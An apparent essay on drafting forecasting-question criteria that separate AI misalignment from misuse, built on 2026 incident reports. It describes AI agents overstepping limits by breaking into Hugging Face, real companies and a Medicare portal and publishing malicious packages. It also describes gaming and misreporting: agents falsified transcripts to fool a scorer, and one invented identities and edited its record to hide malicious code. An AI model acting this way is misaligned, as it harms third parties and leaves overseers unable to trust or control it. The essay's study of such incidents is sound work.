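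The Indian Express (2026) explains the dispute by separating capability failures, in which a system can't complete a task, from alignment failures, in which it completes the task in a way that conflicts with what people expected. Many of the agents in the intrusion cheated because they couldn't do the task, so the incident doesn't fit neatly into either category. Question writers who use the term "alignment failure" should specify whether it includes cases where the agent also fails at the task.

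Accounts differ mainly on the motive. Hugging Face's investigators think the agent inferred that Hugging Face hosted the test's solutions and went to get them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly interested in how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

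OpenAI's account includes parts of each explanation. It describes the search for solutions online as a primary cause, but adds that many agents kept going for days after they had the flag because of what they believed about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong. The scorer never checked the method, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed.

There is no reason to expect 700 agents to share a single motive. One of the main organisers on the board hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be running the programs it was supposed to attack. No human wanted the break-in in any of these accounts, so a question about orders and scope has the same answer under all of them. The answer to a question that requires an AI to pursue "its own goals" depends on the account. OpenAI had set the agents the goal of passing the test, but the agents came up with the plan to deceive the scorer. Lemieux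 and Abouzeid grade the incident high for attribution and medium for explanation, which they mark as contested.

### The five tests applied

| Test | What the evidence shows | Still contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Did a human ask for the harm? | OpenAI asked only for attacks on the assigned programs | No |
| Was the act within scope? | Agents broke a written rule about method and entered systems whose owner had not let them in | No |
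| Did the agents conceal the act from those in charge? | Some falsified parts of their transcripts to fool an automated scorer | Yes |
| Did the operator know of the risk? | Staff had seen earlier escapes, but those leading the response did not grasp their significance | Yes |
| Does the behaviour recur when one condition changes? | It became much rarer when OpenAI changed several conditions at once | Yes |

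The agents ordered one another to attack Hugging Face. One was going to run unauthorised code there but paused after noting that its instructions covered only the assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Such an order could make the attack misuse only if a human was behind it, and nobody has suggested that one was.

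Concealment is harder to judge. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% made a transcript show one command while they ran another, though only in small trials as far as the investigators could tell. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. A false transcript could still have misled OpenAI, which relies on scores to learn what its models can do. But the agents made no effort to disguise their reasoning, which OpenAI could read, and the faked entries apparently did little to help the break-in. If the criteria count a false account only when it helped the harm happen or continue, the resolver doesn't need to settle how to judge the concealment.

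OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks outside systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the set-up, but the comparison can't show which part mattered or whether a plain warning of the harm would have been enough. Outsiders can't rerun the original test because OpenAI has restricted access to the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

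Under the criteria suggested so far, the question would have resolved YES if the damage had been large enough. None of the three contested tests would have prevented this, because AI agents carried out the act, it was outside their scope, and no human asked for it.

### Whether silence permits an act

OpenAI's agents broke a written rule, but in an evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) the same month, the testers had left some of the limits unwritten. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

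In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so they could download tools, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they had not escaped from anything. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive anyone or use the internet against real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, but other agents with correct instructions behaved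 the same way.

The agents arguably had permission. AISI wanted its tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and such attackers often deceive people. It gave the agents a connection to the outside world but no rules about how to use it. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such rules.

The case against treating silence as permission is stronger. Nobody can list everything an agent must not do, so if every unlisted act were permitted, an agent could hardly ever exceed its scope. AISI also had no right to permit these acts. A company can hire someone to test its own locks, but that doesn't entitle him to trick the neighbours into handing over their keys, even if the contract never mentions the neighbours.

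Models have interpreted gaps in their instructions differently. In four incidents at Anthropic that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, the models were falsely told that there was no internet access and were not told which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but took its ability to reach the company as authorisation. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real company.

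The default suggested earlier, which depends on whether the affected system's owner had granted access, covers the price search and Hugging Face, but not all of what happened at AISI. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, which hosted the software project, and propose a change to someone's code. The problems with the agent's proposal were the malicious code and the false identities. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, but those terms would be a poor test because websites forbid many harmless things.

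The default also misses damage to the operator's own systems, since the operator did grant access to those. At Anthropic, for example, an employee's agent started several sub-agents, and one of them deleted other jobs, probably by accident. The same thing in a hospital or a power company could kill people. Fuller wording would be:

> When the record neither permits nor forbids an act, the resolver will treat it as outside the agent's scope if the agent (1) used access that the affected system's owner had not granted, (2) deceived or threatened people who had not agreed to take part, or (3) deleted or shut down something its operator relied on when the task did not call for it. Having an internet connection, a password or a tool does not give the agent permission to do these things, and neither does believing that it was in a test.

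The last sentence is there because AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and calls the evidence "a mixed picture". If the question exempted agents that thought they were in a simulation, it might stay open for years. The drawback is that the question now counts some agents that were honestly confused, though it still excludes the gas failure.

AISI's figures also show why a question about the number of incidents must define "incident". The Institute reports 19 actions in 10 runs, says most came from one agent's sustained effort, and calls all of it a single incident. A market on whether there will be "at least five incidents" could resolve either way on those facts.

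### Misreadings and careless instructions

An agent can also cause harm without exceeding its instructions, when those instructions are unclear or badly thought out. Suppose an agent looks after the patient monitors in a hospital, and several patients die one night because nobody heard an alarm.

In one version, the manager told the agent to "clear the alarms on ward six", meaning that it should dismiss a backlog of old notifications. The agent misread this and switched the alarms off, which a resolver would normally class as a mistake. In another version, he wanted the patients to sleep and told the agent to make sure no alarm sounded on the ward all night. The agent silenced the alarms, which was the only way to follow this careless instruction. The agent exceeded its scope only in the third version, where he asked for fewer false alarms and it broke into the manufacturer's servers and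 changed the settings of every monitor the company had sold.

News reports may not help to tell these cases apart, because they tend to describe what the agent did and not its instructions. Fortune (2026) mentions two earlier cases in which a model got out of its sandbox, but only OpenAI's model exceeded its instructions. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped because its testers had told it to try, and it emailed a researcher about its success. The OpenAI model got around its restrictions to post test results on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them to an internal Slack channel.

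Even experts often give careless instructions. During training, OpenAI told one agent to publish a post on a test website with an "updated" time showing a particular date in 2025. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time there. The training process rewarded it for this. The person who wrote the task presumably didn't realize that completing it would require taking over the machine.

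Impossible tasks are different because no method can achieve them, so an instruction to complete one doesn't require any particular harm. Breaking into Hugging Face didn't make OpenAI's tasks any more possible, and an agent could always have reported that it was stuck. This counts against the argument that OpenAI in effect asked its agents to cheat by setting tasks with no legitimate solution.

However laypeople would divide the cause between a careless user and the AI, a question with only YES and NO as answers needs a rule for these cases. One that relies mostly on the written instruction would be:

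An instruction permits any act that its words reasonably cover, even if the person who gave it meant something else, unless the agent had read something that made the intended meaning clear. It also permits any harm that the agent could not have avoided while carrying it out. It does not permit the agent's harmful means if the agent could have carried out the instruction without the harm, or if the instruction was impossible to carry out.

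Under this rule, a question about agents that exceed their scope counts the attack on the manufacturer and excludes the other two versions. If the agent had read a note explaining that "clear" meant "dismiss", the misreading would count as well. (The rule isn't enough for the freight case, where the original order was itself criminal.)

A serious objection to excluding the case of the manager who wanted a quiet night is that an agent that silences the alarms knowing patients may die looks misaligned to many people. A sensible nurse would have asked whether he really meant it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct of AISI's agents "genie behavior", which suggests granting a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Shah and colleagues' definition would also count the silenced alarms if the agent had enough information to predict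 the deaths. But if such events counted, a resolver would have to decide which orders an agent ought to have questioned, and people would disagree about that in every case. A writer who still wants to include them can replace the second sentence of the wording with one that counts an instructed action if the person who gave the instruction didn't foresee the harm and the logs show that the agent did.

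### Negligent operators

People who blame OpenAI for the Hugging Face intrusion have plenty of evidence. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May, and on 27 June they decided not to stop the test that had set off an alert. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken control of Artifactory. It was not using its usual monitors of the agents' reasoning during these tests, and it says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

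How negligent this was is debatable. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that tests like this were "totally normal" and that the industry had run them for years, though he thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world. The victim, Hugging Face, also made a mistake, since according to Lemieux and Abouzeid its security software detected the attack but failed to alert the team on call.

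If a question excludes negligence, as Metaculus 7814 does, the resolver has to settle all of this. If the same agents had done a billion dollars of damage, the question could have resolved NO because of the negligence clause, even though the agents' behavior would have been just as unexpected.

Poor containment isn't enough to explain the attack, so Newport's reading, that the real issue was sloppiness, doesn't justify such a clause. Some of the agents that found the message board refused to take part, even though they worked under the same weak controls as the agents that attacked. One wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical. We won't." Refusals were rare, however. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in, but so would agents that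 stayed within their instructions, and a question about misalignment is about the agents' behavior.

One kind of operator does deserve different treatment. Suppose a trading company discovers that its agent has been breaking into a competitor's servers, likes the information it brings back, and leaves it running. Nobody ordered the first break-in, but the company has chosen the later ones. The wording can cover this without excusing every event that a more careful operator would have prevented:

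> Poor testing, weak containment, missing monitors and ignored warnings do not exclude an event, whether the developer, the operator or the victim was at fault. They also do not make an event count if the AI system stayed within its scope. But if evidence shows that someone who could have stopped the system learned that it was causing harm of the kind counted here, and let it continue because they wanted the results, the resolver will treat any later harm as requested by that person.

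The last sentence would not apply to OpenAI's decision on 27 June. The staff knew that agents were probing the company's own network, but the attack on Hugging Face had not begun, and there is no sign that anyone wanted what the agents might obtain.

### METR's incident scores

A question writer might prefer to use someone else's judgement of how far an agent went. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and it contained 44 by June 2026. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). In 25 of the incidents, the agent showed some degree of both.

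Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier, rating overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

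These scores would be a poor substitute for a threshold of deaths or damage because they don't measure either. An agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators with a password it already had might score low for overreach, since any human with the password could have done it, while an agent that cleverly escaped from a sandbox and then did nothing could score much higher.

METR's scores could still help to show that an agent exceeded its scope. They depend on what the user intended, so a model that faithfully helps a criminal would not qualify. But METR chooses which incidents to include, and it may never score the one a question depends on. Of the 44 incidents, METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. All but three of the public cases came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR warns that it can't rule out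 much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

The AI grader is another reason for caution. Seven of the incidents involve Claude Opus 4.7, which is also the grader, and nobody knows whether it is too lenient on its own conduct. Wijk and colleagues had a related problem using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one summary, it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description. A later grader could also give the same incident a different score, so the resolution of a question that requires "an overreach score of at least 7" would depend partly on which model METR was using.

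The tiers are safer than the exact scores, since each corresponds to a kind of behaviour that people can check. A question could use them in this way:

If METR has published a grade for the event by the resolution date, an overreach grade above the lowest tier is evidence that the agent exceeded its scope. A missing grade is not evidence either way. Whatever the grade, the event must still have caused the required number of deaths or amount of damage.

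A separate question could be whether METR will place any incident in the top tier for overreach before a certain date. It would be easy to resolve, and the answer would be some evidence of how hard agents are becoming to control, but little evidence of how many people they are likely to kill.

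## Relying on official investigations and company reports

The prompts, permissions and logs that a resolver needs usually belong to the company that ran the AI system. The public learns about them when somebody with access publishes a report, and such reports tend to include a conclusion about what went wrong. A question writer can let that conclusion decide the answer, for example by specifying that the question resolves YES if an official inquiry blames the deaths on a misaligned AI.

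Deferring to investigators helps because an investigator with the logs knows far more than a resolver relying on news reports, and because forecasters can see beforehand whose judgement will count. But forecasters must then predict whether the investigator will publish anything before the deadline, and with what definitions. An inquiry into who is liable or which laws to change may never classify the event as misalignment or misuse.

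Most of these problems come from letting the investigator or company decide whether an event counts as misalignment or misuse. A resolver has to rely on others to learn whether an AI agent broke into a company's servers and what its instructions were. Once those facts are public, the resolver can classify the event using the question's own definitions, whatever the investigator calls it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

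After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three among 141,006 test runs. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed the break-ins.

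Like OpenAI's test, the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built them. A configuration error had left the internet connection open, although Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database of several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

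Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that surrounds a model during a test. It reached this view mainly because the models had been told they were offline and treated what they found as part of the exercise. It conceded that the distinction isn't sharp and that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have.

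A month later, Anthropic partly changed its explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The full assessment followed on 9 September, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. In it, Anthropic wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

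The September assessment also added facts missing from the July report. It described a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July search had missed the transcripts of this incident, and Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report leaves out.

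Anthropic's researchers based the new explanation mainly on the models' actions and written reasons. They checked those reasons with reruns and analyses of the models' internal activations. In the reruns, they restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the output of single steps without the preceding context, were also much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The internal research model continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance in the original run. In July, Anthropic had cited its decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models.

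Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% is not a rate for the real world. These figures compare different models on one task, so they are weaker evidence about why Mythos 5 acted than the edited transcripts, in which the model stayed the same while the evidence changed.

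The September explanation seems better supported than the July one, though it is still a company's account of its own product, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause. A revision could also be more favourable to the company. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about how to investigate suspicious behaviour in models, points out that a bad action alone doesn't show misalignment, because the model may have had benign reasons. A resolver who waits should therefore expect a more accurate explanation, but not necessarily one that is worse for the company.

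### What a question that closed in August would have recorded

| Question about the incidents | 15 August | After the post of 31 August | After 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Claude models break into real organisations' systems? | YES | YES | YES |
| Did the agents exceed their scope without a human asking for the harm? | YES | YES | YES |
| Does Anthropic attribute the incidents at least partly to misalignment? | NO | YES | YES |
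| Does Anthropic describe them as mainly an alignment failure? | NO | Unclear | Open to dispute |
| How many incidents has Anthropic disclosed? | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Did any of them happen before April 2026? | NO | NO | YES |
| Did a model pursue a goal beyond its task? | NO | NO | NO |

The answer about scope uses the default suggested earlier for cases where the affected system's owner never granted access, and nobody revised the facts behind it. A resolver who answered NO to the misalignment question on 15 August would have resolved it correctly, but anyone who later treated that NO as evidence about Claude would be misled.

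A resolver could easily have missed Anthropic's partial revision when settling a question that closed "at the end of August", because Anthropic published it on the last day of the month. The July page kept its original conclusion even after the August post appeared, and its only update, dated 3 August, corrected the name of a test. The AI-generated text of *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated 1 September in the OECD's incident monitor, still attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Someone who relies on a saved link or a database entry may therefore get an explanation that Anthropic has since abandoned.

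### The Medicare portal

Anthropic's explanation changed after the incidents became public, but in an Australian case the public did not learn of the event for months. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data.

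Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the incident, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, to report a "security vulnerability". It sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email was sent.

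The government ordered a rapid review that month. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). By 10 November, day 144, the government had accepted the review's recommendations. The emails and texts became public on 23 November, day 157.

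Suppose a question had asked whether AI agents would break into Australian government systems by 30 June, and a resolver had ruled on 1 September. The resolver would have answered NO, and only OpenAI would have known that this was wrong. The criteria should also name a time zone, because the break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

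The official response did little to establish whether the event was misalignment or misuse. The government plans to make companies report misaligned conduct, but Infobae notes that its statement doesn't explain what counts as a model going out of control. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, says the agent broke no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The event therefore would not have met the terms of a forecasting question that required a prosecution.

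Delays of this length may become less common. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to notify the New South Wales state government of another improper access within 48 hours. But a question about catastrophes has to work even for the least careful developer, so its writer shouldn't assume that every company will report incidents as quickly.

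### What each source can settle

Developers usually publish first and know most about the event, and they sometimes state directly whether it was misalignment, misuse or an operational failure. They also have the most obvious interest in how it is classified. A developer may prefer to report an operational failure, which suggests that better isolation would fix the problem, because a misaligned model casts doubt on the product. If a customer was involved, the developer may prefer to call the event misuse, while the customer may prefer to attribute it to misalignment.

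It is unclear whether Anthropic's September revision was an admission against the company's interest, which could be a reason to give it extra weight. It looks like one, but Anthropic also cites the difficulty of assessing alignment as a reason to slow down frontier AI development, a policy it supports. A resolver who had to rate every company's motives would soon be arguing about politics.

Independent reviewers come closest to answering the question forecasters care about. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. A copy of METR's list of updates from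 about 23 November contains no report on the four incidents, but it also omits METR's August report on Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence that no such report exists. METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the study is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

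Reviewers depend on the companies they review, even when the companies don't pay them. METR accepts no payment for this work but has received access and tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Publication terms also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. A veto is a problem because readers never see the reviews a company blocks.

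In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely and disclose where redactions affected those conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. If METR's report on the incidents is published on similar terms, a resolver will be able to cite its conclusion but not check it.

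Government inquiries can sometimes compel companies to hand over evidence, which reviewers and journalists cannot do. But inquiries are slower, and the officials who commission them choose the questions. Australia's review led to recommendations about safety standards, a new regulator and criminal penalties. These are useful to a government preparing AI legislation, but they don't establish what an agent was doing. Governments may also have to explain their own failures, such as an unread email.

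Even in aviation, where investigators have a long tradition of finding causes, they can take years and still disagree. In December 2022, Ethiopia published its final report on the March 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which had taken part in the investigation, objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

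Courts are usually even slower, and a settlement may leave no findings at all. They decide whether a person or company is liable, so they address whether the cause was misuse or misalignment only in passing. Convicting a man of ordering an AI agent to attack a hospital establishes misuse. Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing harm. A conviction for that would show that a company was careless, but not whether the system was misaligned or merely mistaken. Testimony also calls for caution, because a defendant may go free if the court believes his claim that his agent acted alone.

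Press reports are the fastest source, but they mostly repeat what others have said. The day after Anthropic's July disclosure, Chan (2026) reported the company's account for the Associated Press in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Press reports can also introduce errors. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* gives the number of tasks in OpenAI's test as 989 instead of 898. Reporters are more useful when they find documents, as Information Age did. Headlines tend to use words like "rogue", which give a resolver very little information.

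### Legal definitions of an incident

A question writer might want to rely on regulators to separate misalignment from misuse under existing law. The definitions that come closest to making this distinction are in California's SB 53 (2025), the EU AI Act (2024) and its code of practice for general-purpose models (2025), and New York's RAISE Act.

SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident". One entry in its definition is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, which the Act lists separately but doesn't define further. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

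- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is nearly always misuse, and evading control is close to misalignment, but the entry on cyberattacks covers both misuse and misalignment. If the agent in the freight case ran on a large enough model, the seventy deaths it caused would probably qualify under that entry whether the employee had ordered the power cut or forbidden it, because he wasn't supervising the agent when it happened. A resolver therefore couldn't tell misuse from misalignment just from a statement that a critical safety incident had occurred. Anthropic's four incidents would probably not qualify, since nobody died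 or was injured. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition applies regardless of who intended the harm. The code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, separately from cyberattacks and weapons, but it doesn't divide serious incidents in the same way. It does ask that incident reports describe the inputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that somebody circumvented. This is much of the evidence a resolver would want, though the resolver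 may not be able to read the reports.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had the most useful wording for separating misalignment from misuse. It listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as one kind of "safety incident", and listed theft of the model and unauthorised use separately. Later amendments brought the Act's definitions close to California's, so a question that cites the Act should specify the version.

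| Law | Separates loss of control from human use? | Time limit for reporting | Are individual reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Partly | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No; the state publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| EU code of practice | Not in the definition, though reports must cover inputs and safeguards | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
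| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Clearly in the 2025 bill, partly after amendment | 72 hours | Not routinely |

These deadlines are much shorter than the delays in Australia, but most start when a company learns of the incident, and OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in. A fast report may also contain little about the cause. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a catalogue of methods, notes that Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets out what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate.

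The larger problem is that reports to regulators can be secret, so a question that resolves YES when a regulator receives a report of lost control could stay open even after the regulator has one. Question writers can borrow the thresholds for deaths and damage from these laws, because lawyers have already argued over them, but shouldn't make the answer depend on an official filing.

### Ranking sources

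Taken together, these sources are better at establishing facts than at naming categories. The criteria can reflect that:

> The resolver will take facts from the sources listed here and apply this question's definitions to them. A source's use of terms such as "misalignment", "misuse", "rogue" or "operational failure" does not decide the answer. If sources disagree about a fact, the resolver will prefer them in this order: (1) a court, regulator or government inquiry that examined the relevant logs or instructions; (2) an outside reviewer that examined them and could publish its conclusions without the company's approval; (3) the developer's or operator's own account, including any review it could veto; (4) news reports.

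Official bodies rank first only if they have seen the evidence. Otherwise, a minister's remarks at a press conference would outrank the findings of a reviewer who had spent weeks with the transcripts. The ranking also gives the October review of Anthropic's risk report the same weight as Anthropic's own statements. This is harsh on the reviewers, but it seems right because a resolver can't tell an honest review that a company tolerated from one that it found convenient.

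Some question writers will prefer to let a named body decide the category, which is reasonable for a short question. "Will Anthropic state by 31 December that misalignment contributed to the incidents?" is easy to resolve, but forecasters are predicting an announcement, and the title should make that clear.

### Waiting periods and revisions

The resolver should start the waiting period when an event becomes public, because nobody outside the company can investigate it before then. Six months would have been enough for Anthropic's revision, which came 41 days after its first report, and would give METR until the end of January 2027. The resolver should separately allow time for secret events to become public. The January incident took about eight months to do so, so a year seems a sensible minimum.

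> The event must happen by the closing date, in Coordinated Universal Time. If no event that might qualify has become public within 12 months of that date, the question resolves NO. Otherwise the resolver will decide six months after the event became public. If an official inquiry or outside review is still under way then, the resolver will wait up to six more months for its findings.

At worst, forecasters wait two years after the closing date to learn their scores, and traders' money stays locked up for as long. The delay is worthwhile for a question about a catastrophe, because the event will matter for decades and the first week's explanation may well be wrong, but it probably isn't for a question about small incidents. The resolver can publish a provisional answer earlier, provided nobody is scored on it.

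Some revisions will arrive after the decision. Reopening the question each time would mean that no score was ever final, while ignoring them would leave a known error in the record. A compromise is to keep the score and correct the record:

> The resolver will use the latest version of each source available on the decision date, including any later statements the resolver finds from the same source. The resolver will publish the sources used, with their dates. A revision after the decision date will not change the answer, but the resolver will add a note if it would have.

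The ranking settles conflicts between sources of different standing. When two government inquiries contradict each other, the quality of their methods is a better guide than their prestige. Anthropic's July and September reports, for example, came from the same company and drew on many of the same transcripts, but the later one deserves more trust because Anthropic tested the models' explanations with experiments instead of accepting them.

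> If two sources of equal rank disagree about a fact that would change the answer, the resolver will prefer the one that relied on logs, records of instructions or reruns over the one that relied on explanations from the AI system or the people accused. If both relied on similar evidence, the resolver will use all the public evidence to decide which account is more likely. The resolver will ignore disagreements about facts that would not change the answer.

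## Relying on an expert panel

Even if a question's criteria rank its sources, someone still has to apply the definitions to the facts. One resolver can do this for most questions, but after a catastrophe the companies involved will have a lot at stake, and forecasters won't want their scores to depend on one person's opinions about AI. A question writer can instead name a panel of judges or give the decision to a standing council that rules on many questions.

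### A single judge

The simplest arrangement is to name one judge and accept whatever that person says. Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur* resolves according to how Rob Toews grades his own prediction. The market's creator promised to follow his verdict "even if I or others disagree with his decision", and felt free to bet because somebody else would decide. This keeps the creator from deciding the market for profit, but Toews still has a conflict of interest because he would look better if his prediction had come true.

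Traders therefore had to forecast how Toews would judge events as well as what AI would do. His record was one clue. Radical Ventures' *10 AI Predictions for 2025*, a post by the venture firm where he is a partner, counts six of his ten predictions for 2024 as correct. His description of the incident helped less. He wrote that no real AI safety incident had ever occurred, but a trader pointed out that a Tesla had already driven itself into a truck, which could count as one. Toews evidently meant something narrower, but only he could say how much narrower. One copy of the Manifold page shows a price of 48%, and another shows 40%.

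At the end of that year, Toews (2025), in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, marked the first of his ten predictions wrong, so he is at least willing to grade himself down. The market's creator had to accept whatever he decided about the tenth. The creator kept the same rule for Toews's 2026 predictions, one of which became Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*. A named judge is reasonable for that question, since fashion is largely a matter of opinion. But whether a human told an AI system to attack a hospital is a question of fact that one person could easily get wrong, so relying on a single judge is a worse choice there.

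Single judges can at least explain their rules in advance. Oleg Eterevsky, who judges his own market on AI-caused losses, told traders on Manifold that he would resolve a year N/A only if it had borderline events and no clear ones, so one clear event would settle the year regardless of how many borderline ones there were. A panel that first meets after a disaster can't give forecasters that kind of guidance.

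### Councils and large panels

A standing resolution council is a small group that a platform appoints to rule on disputed questions as they arise. Its members get practice, and forecasters can read their earlier rulings to see how they interpret phrases like "asked for the harm". But people who are good at settling disputes about elections and inflation figures may know little about AI agents. The platform also has a conflict of interest in choosing members if it does business with the company whose model is in question.

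A large panel of perhaps fifty experts is harder to pressure than a small one, and one member's odd opinions matter less. But few of the fifty will read a hundred pages of incident reports for a question they care little about, and many will vote on what they remember from the news. A large panel suits a short question that its members can answer from general knowledge, such as which of two studies is better. A panel of five to nine people with time to read the evidence seems better for deciding whether a catastrophe came from misuse or misalignment.

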